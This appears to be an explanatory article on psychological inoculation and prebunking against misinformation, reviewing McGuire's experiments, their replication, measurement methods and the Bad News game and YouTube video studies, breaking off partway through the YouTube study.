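# Inoculation and Prebunking: Building Resistance to Manipulative Persuasion in People and in Language Models

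## What inoculation against persuasion is and how its effect is measured

Psychological inoculation is a method of making people harder to mislead by showing them a weakened form of a manipulative message, along with the reasons it is wrong, before they meet the real one. The social psychologist William McGuire introduced it in 1961, modelling it on vaccination, and later researchers applied it mostly to health and political campaigns. Over the past decade psychologists have revived it as a defence against online misinformation, usually under the name "prebunking", and they now deliver it through short texts, browser games and videos of a minute or two. Researchers can also try it on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, by giving them manipulative arguments and their refutations in advance.

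### The vaccine analogy and the two working parts

A vaccine contains a pathogen too weak to make anyone ill but strong enough to trigger the production of antibodies. Van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton (2020), in *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, apply this analogy to persuasion. The virus corresponds to a persuasive challenge such as a conspiracy theory, illness to a change of position, and antibodies to protective responses such as more critical thinking. The challenge must likewise be strong enough to give people something to defend against but too weak to win them over.

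The argument is weakened mostly by the refutation that comes with it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) explains that once people have seen the fallacy in a claim, they have met the claim in a weak form and have a counterargument ready when they encounter the strong form.

Refutational preemption is the part of an inoculation that shows a weakened attack and explains what is wrong with it. The other part is threat, a warning that an attempt to mislead is coming, which is meant to motivate people to resist. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, describe threat as people's recognition that a position they hold is vulnerable, and treat an explicit forewarning as one of several ways to produce it. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* (2024), a counterargument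 can unsettle people without any warning, although a forewarning tends to work better. In theory people need both parts, since a warning alone alerts them without giving them an answer. How much threat adds is less certain than the theory suggests, and Compton and his co-authors refer readers to a meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains on that question.

A real case makes the parts easier to see. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, set out to protect people's belief that climate scientists agree on human-caused warming. The attack was the Oregon petition, a real document whose promoters claim the signatures of over 31,000 American scientists who deny it. Condensed and reworded, the inoculation message ran like this:

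- *Threat:* Some groups have political reasons for making you think that climate scientists disagree, and they will try to mislead you.
- *Refutational preemption, the weakened attack:* One of their tools is a petition with thousands of scientists' names on it.
- *Refutational preemption, the refutation:* Fewer than 1% of the people who signed have a background in climate science. Some signatures are fraudulent, and the names include Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

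Practitioners often list the weakened attack as a separate part of the inoculation, though the content is the same. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, gives communicators a three-part formula of emotional warning, "microdose" (the weakened attack) and refutation.

### Types of inoculation, and how prebunking differs from correction

The petition message is an issue-based inoculation because it refutes one particular claim. A technique-based inoculation teaches a manipulation technique that many claims share. A false dichotomy, for example, presents two options as if no others existed, as in the test headline "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." Someone who has learned the pattern can in principle spot it in a post about schools or vaccines that no researcher anticipated. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation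 improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, give this as the main advantage, along with the fact that nobody has to settle what is true first. They made videos on five techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and ad hominem attacks. Each video opens with a forewarning, explains the technique and then gives a harmless, humorous example, such as incoherent reasoning from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

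An older distinction separates "refutational-same" messages, which rebut the arguments people will later meet, from "refutational-different" messages, which rebut other arguments. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) classify technique-based inoculation as a form of refutational-different inoculation.

Inoculations also vary in how much the person does. In passive inoculation people read or watch a refutation, while in active inoculation they produce one themselves or play the manipulator. The best-known active example is *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player builds a fake-news empire and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques that include impersonation, trolling and conspiracy theories. The argument for active inoculation is that people who work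 out their own counterarguments are more involved and may remember them longer. Active inoculation does not seem to require playing the villain. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a game about vaccine misinformation, one in which players help four manipulators and one in which players fight them. The version in which players fight the manipulators did better on most outcomes.

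Prebunking is inoculation against misinformation or manipulation before people encounter it, though some researchers use the word for any preventive measure. Debunking corrects a claim after people have encountered it. Debunking reduces false beliefs, and one study found part of the effect still present after as long as two years. But people continue to use a falsehood in their reasoning even after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Corrections also tend to miss the people who believed the claim, and fact-checkers must take claims one at a time while others produce new ones faster. For these reasons, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, recommends prebunking as the first line of defence, along with frequent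 debunking. Prebunking has drawbacks too, since people have to choose to take part, and an issue-based message requires somebody to predict the coming claim correctly.

In practice, many people have already seen the misinformation by the time researchers try to inoculate them against it. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden cite evidence that inoculation still helps such people. The field calls this "therapeutic" inoculation, after vaccines that help patients who are already infected.

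### The standard experiment

Researchers inoculate one group, leave a control group untreated, and then expose both to the same manipulative material. When the study concerns a single belief, that material is an attack message, which is a full-strength persuasive text, and researchers measure people's attitudes after they read it.

In the climate experiment, van der Linden and colleagues randomly assigned 2,167 people to six groups. Everyone estimated, before and after, what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers told participants that they would get one of twenty media topics at random, but the topic was always climate.

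| What the group saw | Change in estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A neutral word puzzle (control) | +0.4 |
| A pie chart stating that 97% of climate scientists agree | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The chart, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The chart, a short general inoculation, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The chart, the short and a detailed inoculation, then the petition | +12.7 |

The petition erased the chart's entire gain. People kept about a third of that gain when they received the short inoculation between the chart and the petition, and about two thirds with the detailed one. The inoculated groups should therefore be compared with the fourth row, not the word puzzle. Because every inoculated group also saw the chart, the design does not isolate the effect of inoculation.

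Cook and colleagues filled that gap by testing inoculation and plain information about the scientific consensus on climate change, separately and together. In one experiment with 714 Americans, the attack was a mock news article that gave contrarian scientists as much space as mainstream ones. People who read no article estimated the consensus at 68.9% on average, and people who read only the article estimated it at 63.5%. Among those who read the article after an inoculation explaining the tactic of false balance, the average was 70.0%, close to the control group's. It was 86.1% among those who had first read plain information about the 97% consensus, and adding the inoculation to that information did not raise it further (83.9%). This measure favors the plain information, because the informed groups had just read the number they were asked to estimate. On a separate scale of acceptance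 of climate change itself, the two treatments had similar results (3.52 with the information, 3.46 with the inoculation, 3.25 with neither).

Technique-based inoculation doesn't defend a single belief, so researchers replace the attack message with a set of test items, usually social media posts. Appel and colleagues call these posts the "full dose" of the attack, and their control group rates the same posts without playing the game. Roozenbeek and colleagues' laboratory studies of the videos are typical. In each, about 1,080 Americans watched either a 90-second inoculation video or a video of similar length about freezer burn, then rated ten posts. For each post, participants saw at random either a manipulative version or a neutral one on a similar subject. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the post used the technique, that they were confident in that judgement, that the post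 was trustworthy, and that they would share it with people in their network.

The size of the effect depends on which of these outcomes is measured. In the false-dichotomy study, it was d = 0.68 for recognizing the technique, 0.48 for confidence, 0.32 for trustworthiness and 0.22 for willingness to share, where *d* (Cohen's *d*) is the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation. The effect was largest for the outcome closest to what the video had taught and smallest for the one closest to what people do online, which was still only a stated intention. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that recognizing a technique when asked about it in a questionnaire also differs from noticing it unprompted while scrolling.

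The choice of test items also matters. Some studies use true and false headlines and others use manipulative and neutral posts, but a true headline can be manipulative. The *Chicago Tribune* once ran an accurate headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, when nobody had evidence that the vaccine was the cause. Van der Linden and colleagues use it to show how a report can mislead without being false. A reader trained to spot manipulation might rightly object to the headline, but a test of accuracy would count that objection as a mistake.

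### Telling better judgement from more suspicion

If people rate false posts as less believable after an inoculation, they may have become better judges, or they may now distrust everything. To separate the two, researchers also need ratings of good items. The simplest measure that uses both is discernment, the gap between how people rate true (or neutral) items and false (or manipulative) ones. In the largest study by Appel and colleagues, the control group gave misinformation an average manipulativeness score of 5.35 out of 7 and other posts about 3.21, a gap of 2.14. Among people who had played the heroic version of the game, the scores were 5.71 and 3.07, a gap of 2.64. The players rated misinformation as more manipulative than the control group did and other posts as less manipulative, as we would expect if their judgement had improved.

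Results are often less tidy. When Roozenbeek and colleagues had 1,216 *Bad News* players rate posts before and after the game, the perceived reliability of misinformation fell from 2.58 to 2.22 on a seven-point scale, but real news fell too, from 5.35 to 5.18. Discernment rose slightly. So did suspicion. (The survey also had only two real news posts and no control group, so the players' second look at the same items may account for some of the change.)

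Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for perception, separates these more cleanly. It assumes that every item seems more or less false to a person. False items seem more false on average, but the impressions left by true and false items overlap, forming two bell curves of equal width. The person calls an item false whenever the impression passes some cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The response criterion is the position of the cut-off, which reflects how ready the person is to call any item false.

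Two percentages are enough to calculate both. Let H be the share of false items that people call false (hits) and F the share of true items that they wrongly call false (false alarms). The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose that before treatment, people call 70% of false items and 30% of true items false. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52, d′ is about 1.05 and the criterion is 0, which means people don't lean toward calling items true or false. Two groups then receive different treatments.

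| | False items called false | True items called false | Discernment (points) | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 70% | 30% | 40 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 60 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Group B | 80% | 42% | 38 | 1.04 | −0.32 |

Both groups now reject 80% of the falsehoods, so a study that tested only false items would report the same success for each. But only Group A has become better at telling true from false. Group B has moved its cut-off, as its negative criterion shows. Its members are quicker to call anything false, so they catch ten percentage points more of the falsehoods but also reject twelve points more of the truths. Researchers disagree about which group real inoculations resemble. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) argue for Group A in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, while critics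 of the games argue for Group B.

The video researchers' field test on YouTube had this limitation. Every test headline contained a manipulation technique, and viewers picked its name from four options. Picking the right name takes more than general suspicion, but without neutral headlines the test could not measure how often the same viewers would see a technique, such as a false dichotomy, where there was none.

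Discernment differed between A and B here, but d′ is still useful because discernment also changes when only the cut-off does. If the people in the example became so suspicious that they called 95% of false items false, with d′ still at 1.05, they would also call about 72% of true items false. Their discernment would drop from 40 points to 23, although their ability to tell the two kinds apart had not changed.

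Papers differ in what they count as a hit, which matters when comparing their results. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* counts a "true" answer to a true item as a hit. Compared with counting a flagged manipulative item as a hit, this leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of the criterion. Short tests can also produce hit rates of 100%, for example when someone sees five manipulative posts and flags all five. The z-score for 100% is infinite, so researchers adjust such rates slightly inward before calculating.

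The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids some of these problems. It uses the whole rating scale, whereas d′ needs a yes or no. A seven-point scale has six possible cutoffs between "true" and "false". Researchers calculate H and F at each cutoff, plot the six pairs as a curve and measure the area beneath it. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false item gets a higher falseness rating than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Unlike d′, it does not depend on the bell curves being the right model, which is why *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* uses it for belief ratings. If the bell curves do hold, AUC in the worked example is 0.77 before treatment, 0.88 for Group A and 0.77 for Group B.

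In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat partisanship as a separate factor, the tendency to accept information that fits one's own views and reject information that doesn't. Neither measure of discrimination captures this tendency, and neither does a single overall criterion. Someone who readily believes claims that favor their side and doubts claims that oppose it can have a criterion near zero, because the two leanings cancel out in the average.

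## The original view: refute a weak attack before the strong one comes

McGuire started with cultural truisms, which are beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and has seldom heard anyone attack. His students, for example, agreed strongly that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal and that penicillin had been of great benefit to mankind. McGuire thought such beliefs were unusually easy to shake, even though almost everyone held them.

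McGuire's reasoning began with selective exposure, the idea that people protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them rather than by collecting arguments for them. He argued that avoidance keeps a belief extreme but leaves its holder without practice in defending it. The holder also has no motive to prepare a defence, since nobody seems to disagree. So the first strong counterargument the person can't avoid does a lot of damage, as a virus would to someone raised in a germ-free room.

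On this account, giving people more reasons to brush their teeth should do little good, because they already agree and see no use for the reasons. McGuire called this kind of message a supportive defence. His alternative was the refutational defence, which later researchers call an inoculation. It tells people that there is a case against brushing, which they did not know, and McGuire expected this small shock to make them start looking for reasons of their own.

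### The first experiment

McGuire and Papageorgis tested this on students in 1961, in *The Relative Efficacy of Various Types of Prior Belief-Defense in Producing Immunity to Persuasion*, using four truisms about health. Foster (1968) lists the truisms in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, a master's thesis that examined McGuire's assumptions. Two were about toothbrushing and penicillin. The other two were that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early and that mental illness is not contagious.

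The experiment had two sessions. In the first, students worked on a supportive defence of some truisms and a refutational defence of others. Some students read their defence, with or without underlining parts of it. Others wrote one, either from an outline of the arguments or with no help. They then rated how true each belief was on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 15 (definitely true). A few days later they read a strong attack, which used the same counterarguments that the refutational defence had refuted, and rated the beliefs again.

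Right after the first session, students who had received the supportive defence held the beliefs more strongly than students who had received the refutational defence. After the attack, students held beliefs with a refutational defence more strongly than beliefs with a supportive defence or no defence.

McGuire and Papageorgis published too little statistical detail for anyone to calculate the refutational defence's advantage exactly. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), who repeated the experiment in *Sixty Years Later*, used the available detail to make a conservative estimate. They put the advantage at a *d* of about 0.68 over the supportive defence and 0.86 over no defence. Both would be large effects for research on persuasion.

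The average scores that McGuire and Papageorgis reported were similar for reading and writing. This is only weak evidence that writing adds nothing, because the writing went badly. Foster reports that about half the students who worked without an outline produced one argument or none, and that those with an outline mostly reworded it. McGuire could fairly take this as a sign that people have no practice in defending truisms. But it also means the experiment hardly tested what happens when people produce a good defence themselves, so researchers can't use it as evidence for or against active inoculation.

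### Why supporting arguments failed

The first experiment did not show why the supportive defence failed. The supporting arguments may have been useless, or people may have had no reason to take them in. In a follow-up from the same year, *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire tried to find out which was true by giving some people both defences.

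He recruited 168 students at the University of Illinois and told them they were helping develop a test of analytic thinking for choosing senior government staff. Each student read messages of about 600 words and underlined the most important clause in every paragraph, which disguised the purpose and made them read closely. One belief, which replaced the one about mental illness, was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. One refutational message refuted the objections that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization among doctors. A supportive message argued that checkups catch illness early. The attack then developed either the two objections the student had seen refuted or two new ones, such as that checkups encourage hypochondria. The experiment took a single two-hour session.

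Students who read neither a defence nor an attack rated the beliefs 12.44 out of 15 on average. The table shows the average ratings after an attack for students who had read a defence first.

| Defence before the attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive, then refutational | 11.68 | 11.30 |
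| Refutational, then supportive | 11.35 | 11.19 |

(The undefended group has a single average because it had seen no refutation, so no argument was "new" to it in this sense. For the same reason, every attack on the supportive-only group counts as new.)

The supportive defence raised belief to 13.48 when no attack followed, higher than any other treatment. After an attack, people who had received it held the belief barely more strongly than people who had received no defence, and the difference was not statistically significant. The refutational defence did not raise belief, but people who received it kept nearly all of their belief when the attack used the arguments it had refuted. McGuire concluded that the immediate gain from a message is a poor guide to the protection it gives. This is still a useful warning for anyone who tests a campaign by asking people how convinced they are when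 it ends.

Against new arguments, neither refutation nor supporting arguments did much alone, but together they kept belief more than a point above the undefended level. McGuire thought that refutation motivates people to defend their belief, and supporting arguments give them material to do so. Without that motivation, people feel that someone is "belaboring the obvious" and ignore the material.

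Some results of the follow-up don't fit this account. If refutation works by showing people that a belief is vulnerable, it should work better when it comes before the supporting arguments. McGuire predicted this, but the order made no difference. He also predicted that a defence would work better after the attack than before it, since a strong attack shows people most clearly that a belief is vulnerable. In fact the two worked about equally well, so this experiment showed no advantage to defending a belief before the attack. McGuire attributed the lack of order effects to the short session. He gave a similar explanation for why refutation alone failed against new arguments, when it had succeeded in a study he ran with Papageorgis that left a gap between defence and attack. He suggested that people may need days to find reasons of their own. That is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing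 the data.

### The replication

For sixty years nobody published a direct replication of the first experiment. Fransen and colleagues preregistered theirs and ran it with students at three Dutch universities. They kept the two sessions, the 15-point scale and some of the original texts, but they made several changes:

- They used two beliefs instead of four. One was McGuire's claim about penicillin, now about antibiotics. The other was new, that it is of great importance to invest in education.
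- Each person received the same kind of treatment on both beliefs. In 1961, students had received different treatments on different beliefs, so one treatment could have affected the response to another.
- Everyone read, and nobody wrote.
- The study took place online, with the attack two to seven days after the treatment.

Of the 1,331 students who started, 679 remained in the analysis. Many had taken part more than once or did not return for the second session, and the researchers excluded 188 for rating one of the beliefs below 10. Students gave those ratings after the treatment, so this last exclusion could have removed students whose beliefs the treatment had weakened. The final groups were similar in size (233, 234 and 212), which makes a large distortion less likely.

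The attack lowered belief in every group. The question is how far.

| Fall in belief after the attack (points) | Inoculation | Supportive message | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both beliefs, averaged | 1.40 | 2.40 | 2.22 |
| Antibiotics | 1.06 | 2.22 | 1.40 |
| Education | 1.74 | 2.59 | 3.04 |

Inoculation beat the supportive message on both beliefs. It also beat no treatment on the average of the two, which was the planned test. On the individual beliefs, it beat no treatment for education but not for antibiotics, where the difference of 0.34 points was well within what chance could produce. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics essays, which date from the original study, may no longer be convincing, and that students may have found it hard to rate antibiotics without any information.

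These falls make inoculation look somewhat better than the final scores do. The inoculated students started lower (12.91) than the supportive group (13.38) and the untreated group (13.13), so they had less to lose. After the attack, the three groups stood at 11.51, 10.97 and 10.91. The inoculated students finished a little over half a point ahead on a 15-point scale, although their belief had fallen by a full point less than the supportive group's and 0.82 less than the untreated group's. Fransen and colleagues defend the change score because it separates resistance to the attack from the treatment's direct effect on belief. The supportive group, which started highest and fell furthest, shows why that matters. But nobody rated the beliefs before the treatment, so we can't tell how much of the starting difference came from the texts and how much from chance. Fransen and colleagues recommend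 that future studies measure belief before the treatment, after it and after the attack.

The supportive message failed, as McGuire predicted. On the topic of antibiotics, it initially put students almost a point ahead of the untreated group, but the attack eliminated nearly all of that lead.

### From truisms to contested attitudes

In the replication's pilot test with 56 students, none of McGuire's original statements qualified as a truism. Their averages ranged from 6.25 to 11.73, below the researchers' threshold of 13. If the theory applied only to beliefs that nobody questions, it would now apply to very few.

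Foster had already doubted that truisms were as sheltered as McGuire supposed. She gave psychology students five minutes to write arguments against a set of statements that included his four truisms. They wrote between two and three arguments per statement, about as many against truisms as against more debatable claims. She concluded that McGuire had underestimated people's ability to defend truisms. That seems hasty, since people can think of an objection without knowing how to answer it. Her result does count against the idea that people have never imagined objections to truisms, though she did not rate the quality of the arguments, so they may have been weak.

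McGuire warned against applying his results to controversial beliefs. People who hold a controversial belief know that others attack it, so they already have the motive to defend it that refutation is supposed to supply. McGuire therefore expected supporting arguments to work better for them than for holders of truisms, and refutation to add less. They might even avoid a refutational message because it would remind them how strong the opposing arguments are. His students also had to read an authoritative-sounding text, and he thought it risky to assume the same results when people choose what they read or when the challenge comes from friends.

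Later researchers applied inoculation to contested beliefs anyway, and some argued that McGuire had misread his own analogy by limiting it to beliefs that nobody had attacked. Szybillo and Heslin (1973) tested it on a controversial issue in marketing and found that the refutational defence still worked better than the supportive one, though every defence they tried gave some resistance. That pattern is closer to what McGuire had predicted for controversial issues than to his results with truisms. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, had people defend a disputed position in conversation and reported results supporting their hypothesis that actually defending it matters.

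Michael Pfau, a communication researcher, became one of the main figures in this extension. In 1988 he and Michael Burgoon published a study of inoculation in a political campaign, where voters have already picked a side and expect the other side to attack it. Because these voters already know that opposing arguments exist, threat only has to persuade them that their own position is vulnerable.

Contested subjects are also harder to study. People start with widely differing opinions, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. Fransen and colleagues point out that many later studies, including Pfau and Burgoon's, measured beliefs only after the attack, so researchers can't tell whether a treatment made people more resistant or simply moved their opinion before the attack.

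### What the studies show together

By 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains had combined 54 cases in a meta-analysis, which found that inoculation produced more resistance to persuasion than either no treatment or supportive messages. Rains later joined the replication team. The values below are the effects from the replication, the meta-analysis and the estimates for 1961, given as *d* and converted from the measure that the replication team used.

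| | Inoculation over supportive message | Inoculation over no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 1961 (estimated) | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Fransen and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Banas and Rains | 0.22 | about 0.43 |

In the replication, the advantage of inoculation over no treatment was half the 1961 estimate and almost identical to the meta-analysis average. It is therefore more realistic to expect an effect of about 0.4 when inoculation protects a particular belief, at least in experiments where researchers ask people to read both the treatment and the attack.

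The results in the other column differ more. With truisms, inoculation was well ahead of supportive messages in both 1961 and 2023. Its lead is less than half as large in the meta-analysis, which includes many contested subjects and none of McGuire's own experiments (he reported too few statistics). This fits McGuire's view that supporting arguments help people who already know their belief is under attack. But it doesn't prove him right, because the studies differ in many other ways and only about half of those in the meta-analysis had a supportive group. Still, it suggests that for a subject like vaccination today, plain supporting arguments come closer to matching inoculation than the truism experiments imply.

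Banas and Rains's meta-analysis did not confirm some of the theory's predictions. Resistance did not rise significantly with the amount of threat or with how involved people were in the issue, and the results did not support McGuire's idea that protection first grows and then fades. The threat result is the most troubling for the original view, in which threat motivates everything else. But comparing studies is a weak test of threat's effect, since a study that produced more threat may also have used a harder subject or a stronger attack. An experiment that varied only the threat would be more informative.

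Fransen and colleagues still accept McGuire's explanation, and they use it to separate his method from newer forms of prebunking. They think a real inoculation concerns the subject of the coming attack and leads people to think of arguments for their own position. They consider teaching people to recognize manipulation a different process, and they doubt it is enough, because someone can know a message is misleading and still be influenced by it. Their own experiment can't settle the point, because they measured how strongly students believed the two statements but not whether the inoculated students had thought of new arguments for them.

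## The prebunking view: teach the manipulation technique, not the single claim

Fransen and colleagues doubt that learning to recognize manipulation is enough to protect anyone. The psychologists who turned inoculation into prebunking think this skill is the protection best suited to online misinformation. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed this view at Cambridge, and Stephan Lewandowsky at the University of Bristol has worked on it with both of them.

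Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden argue that there are too many false claims for anyone to predict and refute each one in time. They also argue that misleading content changes constantly while the techniques behind it largely stay the same.

Cook and colleagues give the example of the "fake experts" technique. A tobacco company once advertised that 20,679 physicians found its cigarettes less irritating. In 1995 the promoters of the Leipzig Declaration claimed to refute the scientific consensus on climate change with 105 signatories, but many of them worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied having signed. The Oregon petition used the same technique, with thousands of signatories from outside climate science. Someone who had learned to ask whether the people cited were experts on the subject could answer all three, whereas a rebuttal of the Leipzig Declaration would not give them an answer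 to the petition.

The researchers call this approach a "broad-spectrum vaccine". *Citizens Versus the Internet* describes the aim as a general competence, which is most useful where fact-checking is costly or nobody has done it. People running such a campaign don't have to judge whose claims are false, so partisans have less reason to reject it.

This approach works only if people can apply a lesson from one subject to another and the techniques account for much of the persuasion. If people believe a claim because it suits their politics, spotting the false dichotomy in it may change little. The second condition is less certain, because according to *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, researchers have paid little attention to whether such techniques cause people to believe misinformation. Most of the experiments below test the first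 condition.

### Fake experts and false balance

Cook and colleagues tested this approach in both of their climate experiments, since neither inoculation mentioned the misleading text that people read afterward. In the false-balance experiment, the inoculation explained how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to make the public think scientists were divided.

The inoculation protected people's estimates of the consensus and also lowered their trust in contrarian scientists. That trust averaged 3.38 among people who read only the misleading article and 3.20 among those who read the inoculation first. Trust in mainstream climate scientists was almost the same in the two groups (3.26 and 3.28), so the inoculation had not made people suspicious of scientists in general.

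The second experiment used the Oregon petition and had 392 American participants in four groups of just under 100. The attack was 406 words from the petition's website. The inoculation consisted of the cigarette advertisement, an explanation of how companies use people without relevant expertise to look authoritative, and a statement that similar tactics appear in the climate debate. It did not mention the petition. The table shows the average estimate of how many climate scientists agree on human-caused warming.

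| | Did not read the petition text | Read the petition text |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.5% | 44.5% |
| Inoculation | 50.4% | 51.6% |

The petition text lowered the estimate by ten points among people who had not been inoculated and did not lower it among those who had. The theory predicts this pattern, but the groups were small and the answers varied widely. The test of whether inoculation changed the petition's effect gave *p* = 0.069, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold.

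The results for politics were clearer. The petition text made strong supporters of free markets less accepting of climate change and made people with little support for free markets more accepting of it. The inoculation removed this polarizing effect, and the results were statistically significant for both the consensus estimate and acceptance of climate change. Cook and colleagues suggest that free-market supporters resent being misled because they see it as an attack on their freedom to be well informed, but they did not measure resentment. The pattern also depends on three factors at once, and the groups were small, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

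The experiment also tested a fairly limited kind of transfer. Readers had to apply what they learned from a cigarette example to climate petitions, but they had already been told to expect the tactic in arguments about climate.

### The Bad News game

*Bad News* teaches six techniques, and the player learns them by using them. The player starts as an anonymous internet user in a simulated version of Twitter and works up to running a fake-news empire. Each of the six levels covers one technique:

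- impersonating people or organizations through fake accounts
- using language that provokes strong emotions
- setting groups against each other (polarization)
- spreading conspiracy theories
- discrediting opponents
- trolling, which means baiting people into an emotional response

The game warns players about fake news and gives them harmless, fictional doses of each technique. Its refutations are less explicit than those in McGuire's essays. Players see each technique from the manipulator's side and have to work out for themselves what is wrong with it, so the designers call this approach active inoculation.

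Roozenbeek and van der Linden first tested the game with a survey inside it, in which about 15,000 players rated the reliability of several posts before and after playing. The researchers had invented the misleading posts so that players could not recognize them from the news. They reported in a 2019 post on Inforrm, the blog of the International Forum for Responsible Media, that players rated fake posts, but not real ones, as significantly less reliable after playing. The effect was similar across age, gender, education and political affiliation.

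The average effect was *d* = 0.52. Effects for single techniques were lower, from 0.16 to 0.36, because a rating of one post varies more at random than an average of several. The players had chosen to take part. There was also no control group, so the effect may come from people rating the same posts more harshly the second time.

To rule this out, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, ran a randomized experiment with just under 200 people. Participants rated 18 invented misleading posts, three for each technique, before and after playing a game for about 15 minutes. Half played *Bad News* and half played *Tetris*. On the seven-point scale, reliability ratings fell by 0.45 among the *Bad News* players and 0.09 among the *Tetris* players, a difference of *d* = 0.60. Repeated rating explains only a small part of the change. The effect was strongest for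 posts that discredited opponents (0.58) and weakest for polarizing posts (0.14). Basol and colleagues suspect that people don't notice polarization as easily when it favors their own side.

*Bad News* players also became more confident in their ratings, but only if they had changed those ratings "in the right direction". Every post in the test was misleading, so the right direction always meant a lower rating. A player who had come to distrust everything would have done as well as one who had learned to spot manipulation. Basol and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the game improved people's ability to recognize real news.

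Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden later tested the game on posts that had circulated online, such as one about a "shadow 'elite' controlling the world". In that survey of 1,216 players, ratings fell by *d* = 0.37 for misinformation and *d* = 0.10 for real news, and the gap between the two widened by only *d* = 0.10.

Players who had been worst at spotting misinformation improved most, as in the first study. But people with an unusually bad first score tend to do better the second time anyway, because part of the bad score was bad luck. Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the game.

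The designers also report similar effects in other languages, and effects that last up to 13 weeks if players get regular reminders. The strongest challenge came from *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, in which four student teams repeated the *Tetris* experiment with more true posts. They found that *Bad News* lowered belief in true posts about as much as in false ones.

### Five videos in the laboratory

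The game reaches people who are willing to spend 15 minutes on it. The videos that Roozenbeek and colleagues made with Google's Jigsaw unit take 90 seconds and can run as advertisements. They tested the videos in six experiments with 6,464 Americans in total, using test posts on different topics from the videos. In these experiments, unlike the *Tetris* one, people also rated neutral posts.

The table gives each video's effect as *d*. For recognition, trust and sharing, *d* measures how much the video widened the gap between people's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. For confidence, *d* is based only on the manipulative posts.

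| Video | Recognizing the technique | Confidence | Trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | – | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.04* | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

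(An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

Every video improved recognition. Averaged over the first run of each video, the effect size was about 0.50 for recognition, 0.21 for trustworthiness and 0.17 for sharing. An effect size of 0.50 means that about 69% of viewers scored above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the video had no effect. For sharing, the figure is about 57%.

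The scapegoating and incoherence videos did worst on the other outcomes. Roozenbeek and colleagues think this may be because the control group was already better at spotting these two techniques, which left less to teach. Even the videos' weaker effects on recognition compare well with the effect of 0.20 that the researchers cite for digital literacy tips, which are short texts on how to spot false news.

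Asking people whether a post is manipulative could influence whether they then say they would share it. The researchers therefore randomized the order of the questions in the repeated experiment, and the video worked in every order. Its effects did not depend consistently on people's politics, education, analytical thinking or belief in conspiracy theories.

### The YouTube study and its single question

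To see whether the videos work outside an experiment, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran the videos about emotional language and false dichotomies as skippable YouTube ads. Over 15 days, YouTube showed them to about 5.4 million American adults who had recently watched a political or news video. About 967,000 people, or 18%, watched for at least 30 seconds.

Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one optional question about a single headline. For the emotional headlines, viewers chose whether the headline contained a command, emotional language, a false dichotomy or none of these. The researchers collected 11,432 answers from viewers and 11,200 from similar users who had seen neither video. Half of the viewers' answers came more than 18 hours after the advertisement.

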